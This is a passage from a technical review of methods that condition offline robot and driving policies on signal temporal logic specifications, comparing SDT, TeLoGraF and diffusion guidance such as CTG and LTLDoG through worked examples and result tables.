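| Suffix | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Subtraction works for a return because a return is a sum, but "always" takes a minimum. At step 0, the suffix is −1 and the margin is 2. Subtracting gives −3, but the suffix at step 1 is still −1. A different update rule wouldn't help, because at step 2 the suffix and the margin are both −1, which is consistent with any suffix of −1 or more at step 3. These two values therefore don't determine the correct one, −0.5. For this reason, Guo and colleagues set the target suffix for every step before the run begins.

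The table also shows a weakness of the suffix. One bad moment can fix its value for many steps, so the first three steps all have the same suffix, which doesn't indicate when that moment will come. The prefix provides some of the missing information. A positive prefix with a negative suffix means that the run has gone well so far but a violation lies ahead, while the reverse means that the violation is over. The prefix also gives the policy a rough memory of events more than K steps ago.

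Training maximises

E[ log π(a|o) + λ · H(π(·|o)) ],

where o contains the prefixes, suffixes, returns-to-go, states and earlier actions of the last K steps. H is the entropy of the policy's action distribution, and its weight λ encourages the policy to keep some randomness. Apart from the entropy term, this is the ordinary cloning objective with extra inputs. The objective does not reward satisfying the formula, so compliance depends on the policy's response to the target.

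A test run goes as follows.

1. The user chooses a target return and a target suffix for every step.
2. The program evaluates the formula on the run so far to get the prefix.
3. It adds the prefix, the target suffix, the remaining target return and the current state to the network's input.
4. The network outputs a distribution over actions, and the robot executes a sample from it.
5. The program subtracts the reward from the target return, moves to the next preset suffix and goes back to step 2.

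Because of step 2, the robot must be able to measure every predicate in the formula while it is running.

### Results on nine robot tasks

The data came from DSRL, a public collection that records rewards and costs at each step. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the collection, which covers 38 tasks according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Guo and colleagues used three settings with three simulated robots each. In Run, a robot earns reward for speed between two boundaries. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that extends outside the safe region. Reach adds goals to visit.

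| Setting | Formula | Data that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | G( inside ∧ (¬slow ⇒ F[1,5] slow) ) | 20.0% |
| Circle | G( ¬inside ⇒ F[1,5] inside ) | 8.52% |
| Reach | the Circle formula ∧ F( ¬goalB U goalA ) | 3.47% |

Guo and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested each resulting policy in 20 runs per robot. They did not test the cost-based methods on Reach because they found it hard to write a cost that captured the formula. The table gives average satisfaction rates. The "simple network" is a small feed-forward network in place of the transformer.

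| Method | Inputs besides the state | Run | Circle | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDT | return, robustness | 97% | 86% | 76% |
| Simple network | return, robustness | 79% | 80% | 65% |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | return, cost | 92% | 49% | not tested |
| Simple network | return, cost | 53% | 62% | not tested |
| Filtered cloning | none | 78% | 49% | 34% |

The most informative comparison is between SDT and the Constrained Decision Transformer, since both are transformers and differ mainly in the label. Robustness labels gave a small gain on Run and a gain of 37 percentage points on Circle. SDT's advantage on Run also seems to depend on the transformer, because the simple network with robustness labels did no better there than filtered cloning. By contrast, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that simple networks match the Decision Transformer on most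 standard locomotion datasets.

SDT also achieved higher reward than filtered cloning. On a scale where 1 is the best reward among compliant runs in the dataset, SDT scored 0.96, 0.89 and 0.75 in the three settings, against 0.78, 0.62 and 0.58 for filtered cloning. However, filtered cloning satisfied the formula more often than SDT with the drone in Run (97% against 92%), as did the simple network with the car in Reach (75% against 62%).

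These satisfaction rates do not measure safety as the benchmark originally defined it. The original cost counts every step in the unsafe region, whereas the Circle formula only requires the robot to return to the safe region within five steps. A robot could spend five of every six steps in the unsafe region and still satisfy the formula. The Run formula keeps the boundary strict and relaxes only the speed limit.

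The Reach formula is also weaker than the task Guo and colleagues describe, which is to reach two goals in sequence. The outer "eventually" lets the "until" begin at any moment, including when the robot arrives at goal A. If the goals don't overlap, one visit to A therefore satisfies that part of the formula, even if the robot visited B first or never visits it. The formula (¬goalB U goalA) ∧ F goalB would require both goals in order. The 76% is evidence about reaching a goal while obeying the Circle rule, not about reaching both goals in order.

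### Choosing the target

Removing either the prefix or the suffix made SDT less safe, and removing the suffix had the larger effect. Only the suffix contains information about the future, so it is the input a user can use to ask for compliance.

The robustness that SDT achieved generally rose with the target and then levelled off. In most tasks it stayed positive even when the target was negative, which is reassuring for safety but also means that the target does not control robustness precisely.

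The best targets were small and fixed, between 0.01 and 0.09 depending on the task. A robot earns the most reward by moving along the edge of the safe region, so compliant runs with high rewards have a suffix close to zero. The average and maximum suffixes of the compliant runs were both too high as targets. A target that started low and rose gradually was too low, so the demand for reward had more influence on the policy. All three alternatives still had higher satisfaction rates than the competing methods.

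Guo and colleagues multiplied either the boundary margin or the speed margin in the Run formula by 10 or 100, and satisfaction stayed between 96% and 99%. This suggests that mixing predicates in different units, such as metres and metres per second, matters little, at least for a formula with two predicates.

Choosing the target is still a practical weakness. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that setting the return target too high or too low generally harms a Decision Transformer. SDT needs both a suitable return and a suitable suffix. If finding them takes trial runs on the robot, the method is no longer fully offline.

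### When a high margin was luck

A more fundamental objection is that a recorded run may have achieved its robustness by luck. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what a return-conditioned policy learns from unlimited data. With robustness ρ in place of the return, it is

π(a | s, ρ) = β(a | s) · P(ρ | s, a) / P(ρ | s),

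where β is the policy that produced the data. An action gains probability if it often led to exactly the requested result. What happened on the other occasions has no influence.

Suppose a robot has two actions. The safe action always satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.1. Half the time, the gamble satisfies the formula with a margin of 1, and otherwise it violates it. The dataset contains both actions equally often.

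| Policy | Chance of gambling | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 50% | 75% |
| Filtered cloning | 33% | 83% |
| Conditioned on a margin of 0.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Conditioned on a margin of 1 | 100% | 50% |

Only the gamble produced a margin of 1, so a policy conditioned on that margin always gambles. It satisfies the specification half as often as the safe action would, and less often than if the user had not requested a margin. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

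A small target like SDT's works in this example, but not in general. Suppose instead that the safe action takes a wide path around an obstacle, with a margin of 0.5, while the gamble passes close to it, with a margin of 0.1 when it succeeds, and hits it half the time. A target of 0.1 now selects the gamble. This version may well be more realistic, since a little noise can cause a collision when the path runs close to an obstacle.

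Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the problem in a simple gambling game. One action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives either 1 or a loss, averaging −2.5. A policy asked for a return of 1 still gambles a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17. They also proved that a policy conditioned on a target reliably achieves it if and only if knowing that a run met the target gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. In the robot example, knowing that the margin was 1 reveals that the gamble succeeded, so the condition fails. The theorem covers any property of a trajectory, including its robustness.

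Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound on the shortfall. Let H be the number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let α be the smallest probability, over starting states, that a run in the data achieves the target return, and let ε be the largest chance at any step that the environment departs from its usual response. If the program updates the target by subtraction, the average return falls short of the target by at most

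ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

If nothing is random after the starting state, ε is zero and the policy achieves what the user requested, provided that the data contain runs that achieve it. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens quickly. For 100 steps, α = 1% and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 1,020, which is useless because no return can exceed 100. The bound doesn't directly apply to SDT, because subtraction doesn't work for robustness.

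Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude highly random environments from their study. Paster and colleagues note that most offline RL benchmarks, including simulated locomotion, have little or no randomness. The SDT results are therefore good evidence for conditioning when actions have predictable effects, but we can infer very little from them about less predictable settings, such as a real robot on a slippery floor.

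### Remedies for luck

Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which sorts trajectories into groups and labels each trajectory with its group's average return instead of its own. One network assigns the groups. A second network is trained to predict the environment's next state from the group, and the first is trained to make those predictions worse. If this succeeds, the groups reflect the agent's behaviour and not its luck. On the gambling game, ESPER achieved the best possible average of 1, against −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won 81% of games, against 57% for the Decision Transformer.

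Applying this to a formula requires care in choosing the label. If the gamble in the robot example gives margins of 1 and −0.2, its average robustness is 0.4, higher than the safe action's 0.1, so conditioning on high average robustness would select the gamble again. The label would have to be the share of runs in the group that satisfy the formula, which is 50% for the gamble and 100% for the safe action.

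ESPER also needs a good predictive model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues acknowledge that its training can be sensitive to settings. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that the groups can still contain information about random events that the policy can't reproduce. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) brings back value estimates, using them to align a return-conditioned policy's behaviour with its target.

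A simpler option is to ignore the size of the margin. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that conditioning on plain success never lowers the success rate below that of the policy that produced the data. Here, success means satisfying the formula, so the result applies to an ideal version of filtered cloning. In the robot example, filtering raises the rate from 75% to 83%. The proof assumes an exact fit, and the policy's input must include whatever history the outcome depends on.

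The improvement can be far from the best available. In a case that Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct, a good action is rare and a bad action is common. If the good action makes up 10% of the data and succeeds 90% of the time, while the bad action makes up the other 90% and succeeds 10% of the time, the successful runs contain both actions equally often. Conditioning on success then raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, although always choosing the good action would give 90%.

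Russo also analyses counting only results above a threshold as successes. In an example with 100 actions, fairly high thresholds improved the policy more than an unbiased measure of success did. Very high thresholds made the policy worse than the original, because they favoured volatile actions over reliable ones. A high robustness target has the same potential benefit and risk.

### Missing combinations and new formulas

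Conditioning can fail even in a deterministic environment if no single recorded run satisfies the whole formula. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a wall. Some recorded runs left the starting area and went up past the goal, while others began at the left and went to the goal. A simple return-conditioned network followed the first kind of run until it met the second, then followed that to the goal, almost as reliably as value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it takes the run's history as input, and no recorded run with that history had turned towards the goal. When the dataset also contained runs that left the starting area in the wrong direction, the simple network failed as well.

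SDT also conditions on the history, with a prefix that starts at the first step, so it probably has the same weakness. This would matter most for formulas with several stages, where a dataset may contain every stage but no complete run. Learning values offline is the usual way to combine partial runs.

SDT's labels are also specific to one formula. Changing the deadline in the Circle formula from five steps to three requires recomputing every prefix and suffix and training a new policy. The network receives only numbers computed from the formula, and the same number can correspond to very different requirements.

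## Giving the policy the formula as an input

If the policy took the formula itself as an input, instead of numbers computed from it, the user could change a deadline by editing the formula, and one model could serve many requirements.

However, if every demonstration came with the same formula, the network could fit the data equally well without using it. To respond correctly to a change in the formula, the network has to be trained on many formulas, each paired with behaviour that satisfies it. Recorded datasets rarely include formulas, so someone has to create these pairs.

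### One template with seven numbers

A limited version keeps the formula's structure fixed and varies only its parameters. Meng and Fan (2024), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, did this to fill traffic simulators with drivers who behave differently but still follow rules. Their STL template has seven parameters: the driving mode (keep the lane, change left or change right), a minimum and maximum speed, a safe distance from other vehicles, a minimum and maximum distance from the lane's centre line, and a maximum angle to the lane. In lane-keeping mode, every limit applies for the full ten seconds of the plan. In a lane change, the lane limits are inside the operator FG ("eventually always"), so the car can take time to reach the new lane but must then stay there.

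The recordings came from nuScenes, a public dataset with 5.5 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. A student spent four days labelling the driving modes. A program then set the other six parameters to the most extreme values in each recording, which makes the recording's robustness exactly zero. If a driver's top speed was 17 metres per second, the maximum speed for that example is 17. No recording therefore counts as a violation. A recording of a driver breaking the legal speed limit becomes an example of driving under a higher limit, and the user can ask for a lower one.

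Each recording has only one outcome, so a driver who kept to the lane provides no example of changing lanes in the same traffic. Meng and Fan generated the missing examples by trajectory optimisation. For each scene and driving mode, they used gradient descent and a simple model of the car's motion to minimise max(−ρ, 0), starting from 64 random control sequences. They then trained a diffusion model on the enlarged dataset, with the scene and the seven parameters as inputs.

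Two additions correct the model's samples at test time. During the last five of 100 denoising steps, optional guidance moves the trajectory along the gradient of its robustness. A small network called RefineNet then adjusts only the trajectories that still violate the formula. Its training loss favours sets of trajectories that are both compliant and varied. The table compares these versions with CTG, an earlier traffic-simulation method that applies guidance at every denoising step.

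| Method | Scenes with at least one compliant trajectory | Compliant trajectories | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory optimisation | 96.1% | 74.6% | 36.2 s |
| Diffusion model, original recordings | 51.4% | 7.8% | 0.08 s |
| Diffusion model, enlarged dataset | 54.8% | 5.0% | 0.08 s |
| CTG | 83.3% | 26.7% | 13.6 s |
| Diffusion model with RefineNet | 78.2% | 44.2% | 0.17 s |
| Diffusion model with RefineNet and guidance | 84.0% | 54.4% | 0.79 s |

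Supplying the parameters as an input did little by itself. Both versions of the diffusion model received them, and at most 7.8% of the trajectories complied. Most of the improvement came from RefineNet and guidance, which both use the robustness of the generated trajectory. The results are therefore better evidence for correcting samples than for conditioning on the parameters.

In 26 difficult closed-loop trials, the car replanned every half-second and followed the best of 64 samples. The full method had two collisions, while CTG and the plain diffusion model had three each, a difference of one trial. The full method has a clearer advantage over CTG in speed. It took 0.38 seconds per decision, while CTG took 9.3, which is far too slow to replan every half-second. In a separate test with a person avoiding an oncoming robot, a model with a penalty for violations in its loss had the highest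 compliance, at 96.6% against 92.1% for the full method, but its trajectories were less varied.

One roundabout scene does suggest that the parameters affect behaviour sensibly. With a maximum speed of 1 metre per second, the car waited for the other vehicles to clear the roundabout. At 4 metres per second, it joined the queue but yielded to faster cars. At 6, it joined and kept its place.

No setting of the seven numbers can express "stop at the sign, then wait until the junction is clear". That requires a different structure.

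### Four templates and 200,000 formulas

*TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) lets the formula's structure vary as well. Meng and Fan describe *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (2022) as the most similar earlier work. That method accepted flexible formulas but needed a differentiable environment and covered shorter formulas and no obstacles.

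TeLoGraF uses four templates, and Meng and Fan add obstacles to each of them, which the robot must avoid throughout.

| Template | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-goal | reach one place in a time window, and sometimes stay there | F[5,20] A |
| Multi-goal | reach any one of several acceptable sets of places | F[0,30] A ∨ (F[0,30] B ∧ F[10,50] C) |
| Sequential | reach places in order | F[0,30] (A ∧ F[0,30] B) |
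| Partial-order | reach some places only after others | (¬B U[0,64] A) ∧ F[0,60] B |

The sequential example permits an early visit to B, provided the robot goes there again after A. The partial-order example forbids the early visit.

Meng and Fan generated 10,000 random formulas per template in each of five simulated environments, for a total of 200,000. Each formula has between 2 and 12 goals and obstacles and is paired with two demonstrations that satisfy it. In Linear, the robot is a point that can move in any direction, and in Dubins it has to steer like a car. PointMaze and AntMaze put a point mass and a four-legged robot in a maze, and in Panda a robot arm reaches for cubes on a table while avoiding red balls. Meng and Fan used 80% of the data for training and the rest for validation.

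### Encoding a formula by hand

TeLoGraF represents a formula as a syntax graph, with one node for each operator and predicate. Take the instruction "reach A between steps 5 and 20, and never enter B":

F[5,20] A ∧ G[0,64] ¬B.

Suppose A is a circle of radius 0.5 centred at (3, 2), and B is a circle of radius 0.4 centred at (1, 1). The graph has six nodes, each with eight features. A dash marks a feature that doesn't apply.

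| Node | Type | Start | End | x | y | z | Radius | Left side of "until"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | and | −1 | −1 | – | – | – | – | no |
| 2 | eventually | 5 | 20 | – | – | – | – | no |
| 3 | always | 0 | 64 | – | – | – | – | no |
| 4 | not | −1 | −1 | – | – | – | – | no |
| 5 | in A | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | – | 0.5 | no |
| 6 | in B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.4 | no |

The value −1 means the node has no time window. In the actual input, the type is an integer code. Edges run from each node to the operator above it, so node 5 points to 2, node 6 to 4, node 4 to 3, and nodes 2 and 3 to 1.

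A graph neural network then updates every node using the nodes directly below it. With h(v) for the current vector of node v, one layer computes

h′(v) = γ( h(v), Σᵤ ψ(h(v), h(u)) ),

where u runs over the children of v, and ψ and γ are learned functions. (An average or a maximum can replace the sum.) In the first layer, node 2 combines its time window with the position of A, while node 4 combines "not" with the position of B. The position of A reaches the "and" node in the second layer, and that of B in the third. After the last layer, the network pools all the node vectors into an embedding of 256 numbers.

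Since a sum doesn't depend on order, A ∧ B and B ∧ A have the same embedding. But swapping the two sides of "until" changes the meaning, so the eighth feature marks the left side.

A flow-matching model of the kind described in the background section takes the embedding and the starting state as inputs, and its usual squared-error loss also trains the graph encoder. This loss never evaluates the formula, so the network can learn that 5 and 20 are times only because demonstrations with those numbers reach the goal between those steps. At test time, the model generates the whole trajectory at once, with 512 steps in the mazes and 64 elsewhere.

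### How often the best of 1,024 samples complies

For each test formula, Meng and Fan sampled 1,024 trajectories and kept the one with the highest robustness, so their satisfaction rates are Success@1024 figures. Choosing the best sample is legitimate here because the planner is given every object's position and can check each trajectory against the formula. It can also detect when all 1,024 fail. However, the check doesn't cover what happens when a robot carries out the chosen trajectory.

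In Dubins, the satisfaction rate was 97% on training formulas and 45% on validation formulas. Training rates were generally close to 100%, so most of the difficulty comes from new formulas. Validation rates were highest in the two mazes, and Meng and Fan suspect that the fixed layout makes learning easier there. Most encoders did well on single-goal formulas in every environment, but rates for the other three templates were fairly low in Linear, Dubins and Panda.

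In their experiments on Vision-TL-Action, Liu and colleagues tested a control model that used TeLoGraF's trajectory generator and exact object positions. Its results show how much the number of samples matters.

| Samples per task | Panda | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69% | 61.46% |
| 16 | 30.21% | 89.06% |
| 64 | 41.93% | 93.75% |
| 256 | 52.34% | 96.88% |
| 1,024 | 59.11% | not tested |

With 64 independent samples per task, 41.93% of the Panda tasks were solved. If every task had the same 4.69% chance of success per sample, the figure would be about 95%, so the successes must be concentrated on easier tasks. For around two-fifths of the tasks, even 1,024 samples didn't include a satisfying trajectory.

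On Panda, the control model failed mostly on multi-goal tasks. With 1,024 samples, it solved only 21.05% of them, compared with 93.59% of sequential tasks and 61.01% of partial-order tasks. Ordering goals was apparently easier for it than working out which combination to reach. On AntMaze, it solved all the sequential tasks and 91.23% of the multi-goal tasks.

Meng and Fan also compared four ways of encoding the formula. Two networks, one of them a transformer, read it as a sequence of symbols, and two used its syntax tree. With all four, the policy satisfied nearly 100% of the training formulas, but the tree-based encoders did better on new ones, mainly in the sequential and partial-order templates. One likely reason is that a sequence model has to learn that "A or B" means the same as "B or A", while the graph encoder has this built in.

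### Speed, and a comparison with guided sampling

Meng and Fan report that TeLoGraF is 10 to 100 times faster than classical planners. Its quick version uses 10 flow steps instead of 100 and achieves a similar satisfaction rate in a tenth of the time. Even with two steps, the satisfaction rate on new formulas in Dubins was 34%, compared with 45% with 100 steps. On Panda, the quick version was 123.6 times faster than a gradient-based planner and 60.7 times faster than a sampling-based one, and it satisfied more formulas than either.

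These figures exclude training, which took 6 to 24 hours per model on one GPU, and the work of producing the demonstrations. A lab with only one formula to satisfy would do better to run the planner. Training a model is worthwhile when new formulas keep arriving and each needs a quick answer.

A version that used a diffusion model instead of flow matching had the highest satisfaction rate in four of the five environments. Flow matching did worse in Dubins and Panda, possibly because the motion there is nonlinear.

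Meng and Fan compared models trained with formulas to guided sampling. They implemented CTG and LTLDoG, which guides samples with a trained classifier, on top of a flow-matching model that received a list of goals and obstacles but no formula, so guidance had to supply all the information about timing and order. The models trained with formulas had higher satisfaction rates overall and were faster because they skip the guidance calculation. In the mazes, however, the learned methods all had similar satisfaction rates.

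This is reasonable evidence for training on formulas, though Meng and Fan wrote both baselines themselves and replaced LTLDoG's LTL classifier with one for STL. Guidance may still help a policy trained this way, since the driving policy did best when it combined formula parameters with a little guidance.

*GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retested TeLoGraF in the same five environments against a successor that receives camera-style images instead of exact object positions. With 1,024 samples, the successor's success rate was 20.31 percentage points higher in Linear and 19.53 higher in Dubins. In Linear, it needed only 16 samples to beat TeLoGraF's result with 1,024. The successor uses a graph encoder that passes information down the tree as well as up, but it also differs from TeLoGraF in several other ways, so the gain can't be credited to the encoder alone. It did slightly worse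 than TeLoGraF in AntMaze, where Liu and colleagues had to fix problems in the original environment and may not have found them all. TeLoGraF's original AntMaze results deserve some caution for the same reason.

### Telling formulas apart and understanding them

Meng and Fan give a theoretical argument for the graph encoder. The Weisfeiler-Leman test compares two graphs by repeatedly relabelling each node based on its own label and its neighbours'. The test can distinguish any two different trees, and a graph neural network can be at most as discriminating as the test. Meng and Fan conclude that a graph neural network can distinguish any two formulas whose syntax trees differ.

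"At most" gives an upper limit, which a particular network may not reach. In a sequential formula with four goals, the last goal is seven edges below the outermost "eventually", and a network with four hidden layers can't pass information that far up. The final pooling still includes the last goal, so the embedding can retain it, but no single node has information about both the first goal and the last.

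The policy needs an embedding that leads to similar behaviour for similar requirements and the same behaviour for equivalent ones. Even an encoder that reached the ceiling might not provide this, since a checksum also gives different formulas different numbers and would be useless for planning. The gap between 97% and 45% in Dubins suggests that the encoder can identify the training formulas but has not fully learned what their parts mean.

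Equivalent formulas are a problem for any encoder based on syntax. "Always safe and slow" can be written as G(safe ∧ slow), with four nodes, or G safe ∧ G slow, with five. F[0,20] A, with two nodes, means the same as F[0,10] A ∨ F[10,20] A, with five. Conversely, F[5,20] A and G[5,20] A differ only in the type of one node, but the first requires a brief visit and the second a stay of 16 steps. An encoder that distinguishes all trees gives equivalent formulas different embeddings, so the rest of the network has to learn from examples that the difference doesn't matter.

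Meng and Fan tested this by duplicating branches, for example changing A ∧ B to A ∧ B ∧ B. The requirement stays the same, so a network that responded only to a formula's meaning would do equally well. In Linear, where the formulas averaged 17 nodes, they added as many as 86 more. Every encoder got worse as the number of duplicates grew. The tree-based encoders declined less, and in most cases they did better on the altered formulas than the sequence models did on the originals.

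The control model in the Vision-TL-Action experiments had the same weakness. In AntMaze, its Success@256 fell from 96.88% to 92.19% with one redundant branch and to 87.50% with up to three. The drop to 87.50% amounts to six more failures among 64 tasks. The image-based model did not show this drop. It keeps a separate vector for each node when it combines the formula with the image, instead of pooling the vectors first, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether this was the reason.

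An automaton is one way to get closer to a formula's meaning, since it describes which sequences of events are acceptable, regardless of how the formula is written. GraF-VTA can take the output of a pretrained automaton encoder as a second input. On Panda, adding this input left the overall Success@256 at 62.50%, as the model solved three more partial-order tasks and three fewer of the others. The automaton also leaves out the time bounds, so it can't replace the syntax graph for STL.

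### Where the demonstrations come from

TeLoGraF's training data had to be created specifically for it. One objection is that the network seems unnecessary if a solver can already find a trajectory for each formula, but has nothing to train on if the solver can't. The method also looks more like cloning a planner than learning from an existing dataset.

The solver works in advance, so it can run for longer. In Linear, Meng and Fan ran it from eight starting positions, with eight random control sequences each, and kept only the trajectories that satisfied the formula. The network learns only from the solver's successful trajectories, which may be why it could satisfy more Panda formulas than the same kind of solver did at run time.

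A formula can also be written afterwards to fit a trajectory. Meng and Fan did this in part for the mazes, where they couldn't use gradients. They generated a formula without time windows, used a search algorithm to find a route, and had a controller follow it. They then chose time windows that the completed run satisfied and checked the result. The driving policy's speed limits and safe distances came from recordings in a similar way. In principle, this works without a solver for any dataset in which a program can evaluate the predicates.

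A formula fitted to a recorded run can only describe something the robot already did. In the mazes, the time windows follow the controller's usual pace, so a model that ignored them and went to the right places might often arrive on time. This could also help explain the high satisfaction rates there. A solver can instead produce a hurried or roundabout trajectory that no recording contains.

The method needs a lot of behaviour to learn from. When Liu and colleagues trained their AntMaze control model on 503 trajectories instead of 39,805, its Success@256 fell from 96.88% to 39.06%. Fitting several formulas to each trajectory would produce more training pairs from a small dataset, but it wouldn't add new behaviour.

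## Steering a trained generative model with the specification

A policy that takes formulas as input needs thousands of them in training, each paired with behaviour that satisfies it. With guidance, a developer trains a diffusion model once, on recordings without formulas, and the user imposes each new requirement at test time through the gradient of the robustness. Guidance is attractive more for its flexibility than its accuracy, since Meng and Fan's models trained on formulas did better overall than guided sampling.

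### Guidance from Bayes' rule

For a trajectory τ and a formula φ, Bayes' rule gives

p(τ | φ) = p(τ) · p(φ | τ) / p(φ).

After taking logarithms and the gradient with respect to τ, the last factor disappears because it doesn't depend on τ:

∇ log p(τ | φ) = ∇ log p(τ) + ∇ log p(φ | τ).

A trained diffusion model already provides the term ∇ log p(τ), called the score, which points towards more plausible trajectories. Guidance only has to add the other term, which points towards trajectories more likely to satisfy the formula.

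However, a finished trajectory either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so p(φ | τ) is 1 or 0 and has no useful gradient. *LTLDoG* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a probability proportional to e^ρ, where ρ is the robustness, and the extra term becomes ∇ρ. With this substitution, a trajectory with robustness −1 still gets about 14% of the weight of an equally plausible one with robustness 1, so even a perfect sampler would produce some violations.

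Denoising also works on noisy trajectories, while the formula is about the finished one. An exact calculation would average over every clean trajectory that the noisy one might become. Feng and colleagues use a single estimate:

τ̂ = ( τᵢ + (1 − ᾱᵢ) · s(τᵢ) ) / √ᾱᵢ,

where τᵢ is the noisy trajectory at step i, s is the score, and ᾱᵢ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. They evaluate the formula on τ̂ and pass the gradient back to τᵢ.

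### One denoising step

The CTG method in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly simpler version, which applies the gradient to the mean of the next, less noisy trajectory. Suppose a vehicle moves along a line and must always stay within a limit of 6.

1. The network proposes the positions 5, 7 and 5.5 as the mean.
2. The margins are 1, −1 and 0.5, so the robustness is −1.
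3. With a plain minimum, the gradient is (0, −1, 0), because only the second position affects the result.
4. A step of size 0.4 would lower the second position to 6.6. If the maximum change is 0.3, it stops at 6.7.
5. The program adds a little noise and starts the next denoising step.

The network processes the whole trajectory again. It may smooth the neighbouring positions to fit the lowered second position, or raise that position again because the training data favour 7. Zhong and colleagues set the maximum change according to the amount of noise in each step, so the corrections shrink as the trajectory becomes less noisy.

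Their network generates accelerations and turning rates, which a simple vehicle model converts into positions. The gradient passes back through that model, so guidance cannot move a car directly sideways.

### Traffic that follows rules

Zhong and colleagues trained CTG on the nuScenes driving recordings and simulated 100 other scenes for 20 seconds each, with every vehicle replanning twice a second. For each plan, they guided several samples and kept the one that best satisfied the rule. The table compares this method with unguided random samples. Violations are measured in different units in each row, and lower is better throughout.

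| Rule | Violation, unguided → guided | Departure from realistic driving | Vehicles that crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey a speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 30.1% → 16.5% |
| Drive at half the recorded speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.396 → 0.855 | 30.1% → 17.9% |
| Avoid collisions | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 30.1% → 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 30.1% → 45.5% |
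| Reach a waypoint | 7.052 → 1.943 | 0.396 → 0.564 | 30.1% → 38.7% |

Guidance made a large difference to four of the five rules, but it made driving less realistic for every rule except the speed limit. Realism here means accelerations and jerks similar to those in the recordings. The rule about staying on the road had little effect on whether vehicles did so, and the overall failure rate rose by half. Guidance from a formula that covers only one danger does not steer the sampler away from the others.

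In tests with the speed limit, keeping the best of several unguided samples barely helped and left a violation of 1.327. Guidance alone reduced the violation to 0.039, and doing both reduced it to 0.019. Optimising only the finished trajectory was worse on every measure than guiding it during denoising, which supports letting the model respond to each correction. Taking five gradient steps instead of one cut the violation further, to 0.016, but made the driving less realistic. Without the vehicle model, at least 61% of vehicles crashed or left the road.

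### Guidance for true-or-false formulas

LTLDoG applies guidance to LTLf, whose propositions are either true or false. Feng and colleagues replace each proposition with a signed distance. For example, they replace "the robot is in this circle" with the circle's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre. If the radius is 0.5, a robot 0.3 from the centre scores 0.2, and one 0.9 away scores −0.4. Smooth minimums and maximums then combine these values as they would in STL, so the formula has a gradient.

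This version, LTLDoG-S, works with any LTLf formula whose propositions have such a distance. For other cases, LTLDoG-R trains a second network, the guide, to predict the satisfaction value from a noisy trajectory and a graph of the formula. The trajectory model still learns without formulas, but the guide is trained on them and handles new formulas only if they share the template of the training formulas. Training the guide on graded values worked better than training it on true-or-false labels. In the smallest maze, 52.1% of runs with new formulas succeeded with graded values, compared with 41.8% with true-or-false labels.

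The first maze task was to reach a goal while avoiding three blocks. The printed formula only forbids being in all three at once, which is presumably a mistake, since no path could violate it if the blocks are separate. The comparison included *SafeDiffuser* (2023), which adjusts each denoising step by the smallest amount needed to enforce an obstacle constraint.

| Method | Plans that avoid the blocks | Executed runs that avoid them | Reward, ignoring violations |
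|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 9.5% | 11.0% | 142.2 |
| *SafeDiffuser* | 99.4% | 12.3% | 135.8 |
| LTLDoG-S | 99.0% | 73.0% | 97.3 |
| LTLDoG-R | 98.8% | 92.0% | 127.1 |

*SafeDiffuser*'s plans would almost always have been safe if followed exactly, but they often contained jumps that the controller couldn't follow. Both versions of LTLDoG could plan a detour.

Feng and colleagues then generated 200 random formulas about visiting regions in order, such as "don't enter region 3 until you have reached region 5". They trained LTLDoG-R's guide on 80% of the formulas and kept the rest for testing. The table gives satisfaction rates on the test formulas, first for the plan and then for the executed run.

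| Maze | No guidance | LTLDoG-S | LTLDoG-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 33.9% → 34.1% | 82.7% → 56.6% | 57.7% → 52.1% |
| Medium | 11.6% → 10.1% | 68.4% → 28.7% | 43.3% → 30.6% |
| Large | 11.6% → 11.5% | 66.6% → 24.9% | 57.5% → 39.0% |

The walls made some of these formulas impossible to satisfy, so no method could reach 100%. In the two larger mazes, LTLDoG-S's success rate fell by more than half between planning and execution. LTLDoG-R planned fewer compliant trajectories, but more of them remained compliant when executed.

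In the large maze, LTLDoG-R succeeded in 47.4% of runs on training formulas and 39.0% on test formulas. LTLDoG-S, which never trains on formulas, fell by almost as much, from 32.6% to 24.9%. The test formulas were apparently harder, so LTLDoG-R's drop is weak evidence about how well its guide generalises.

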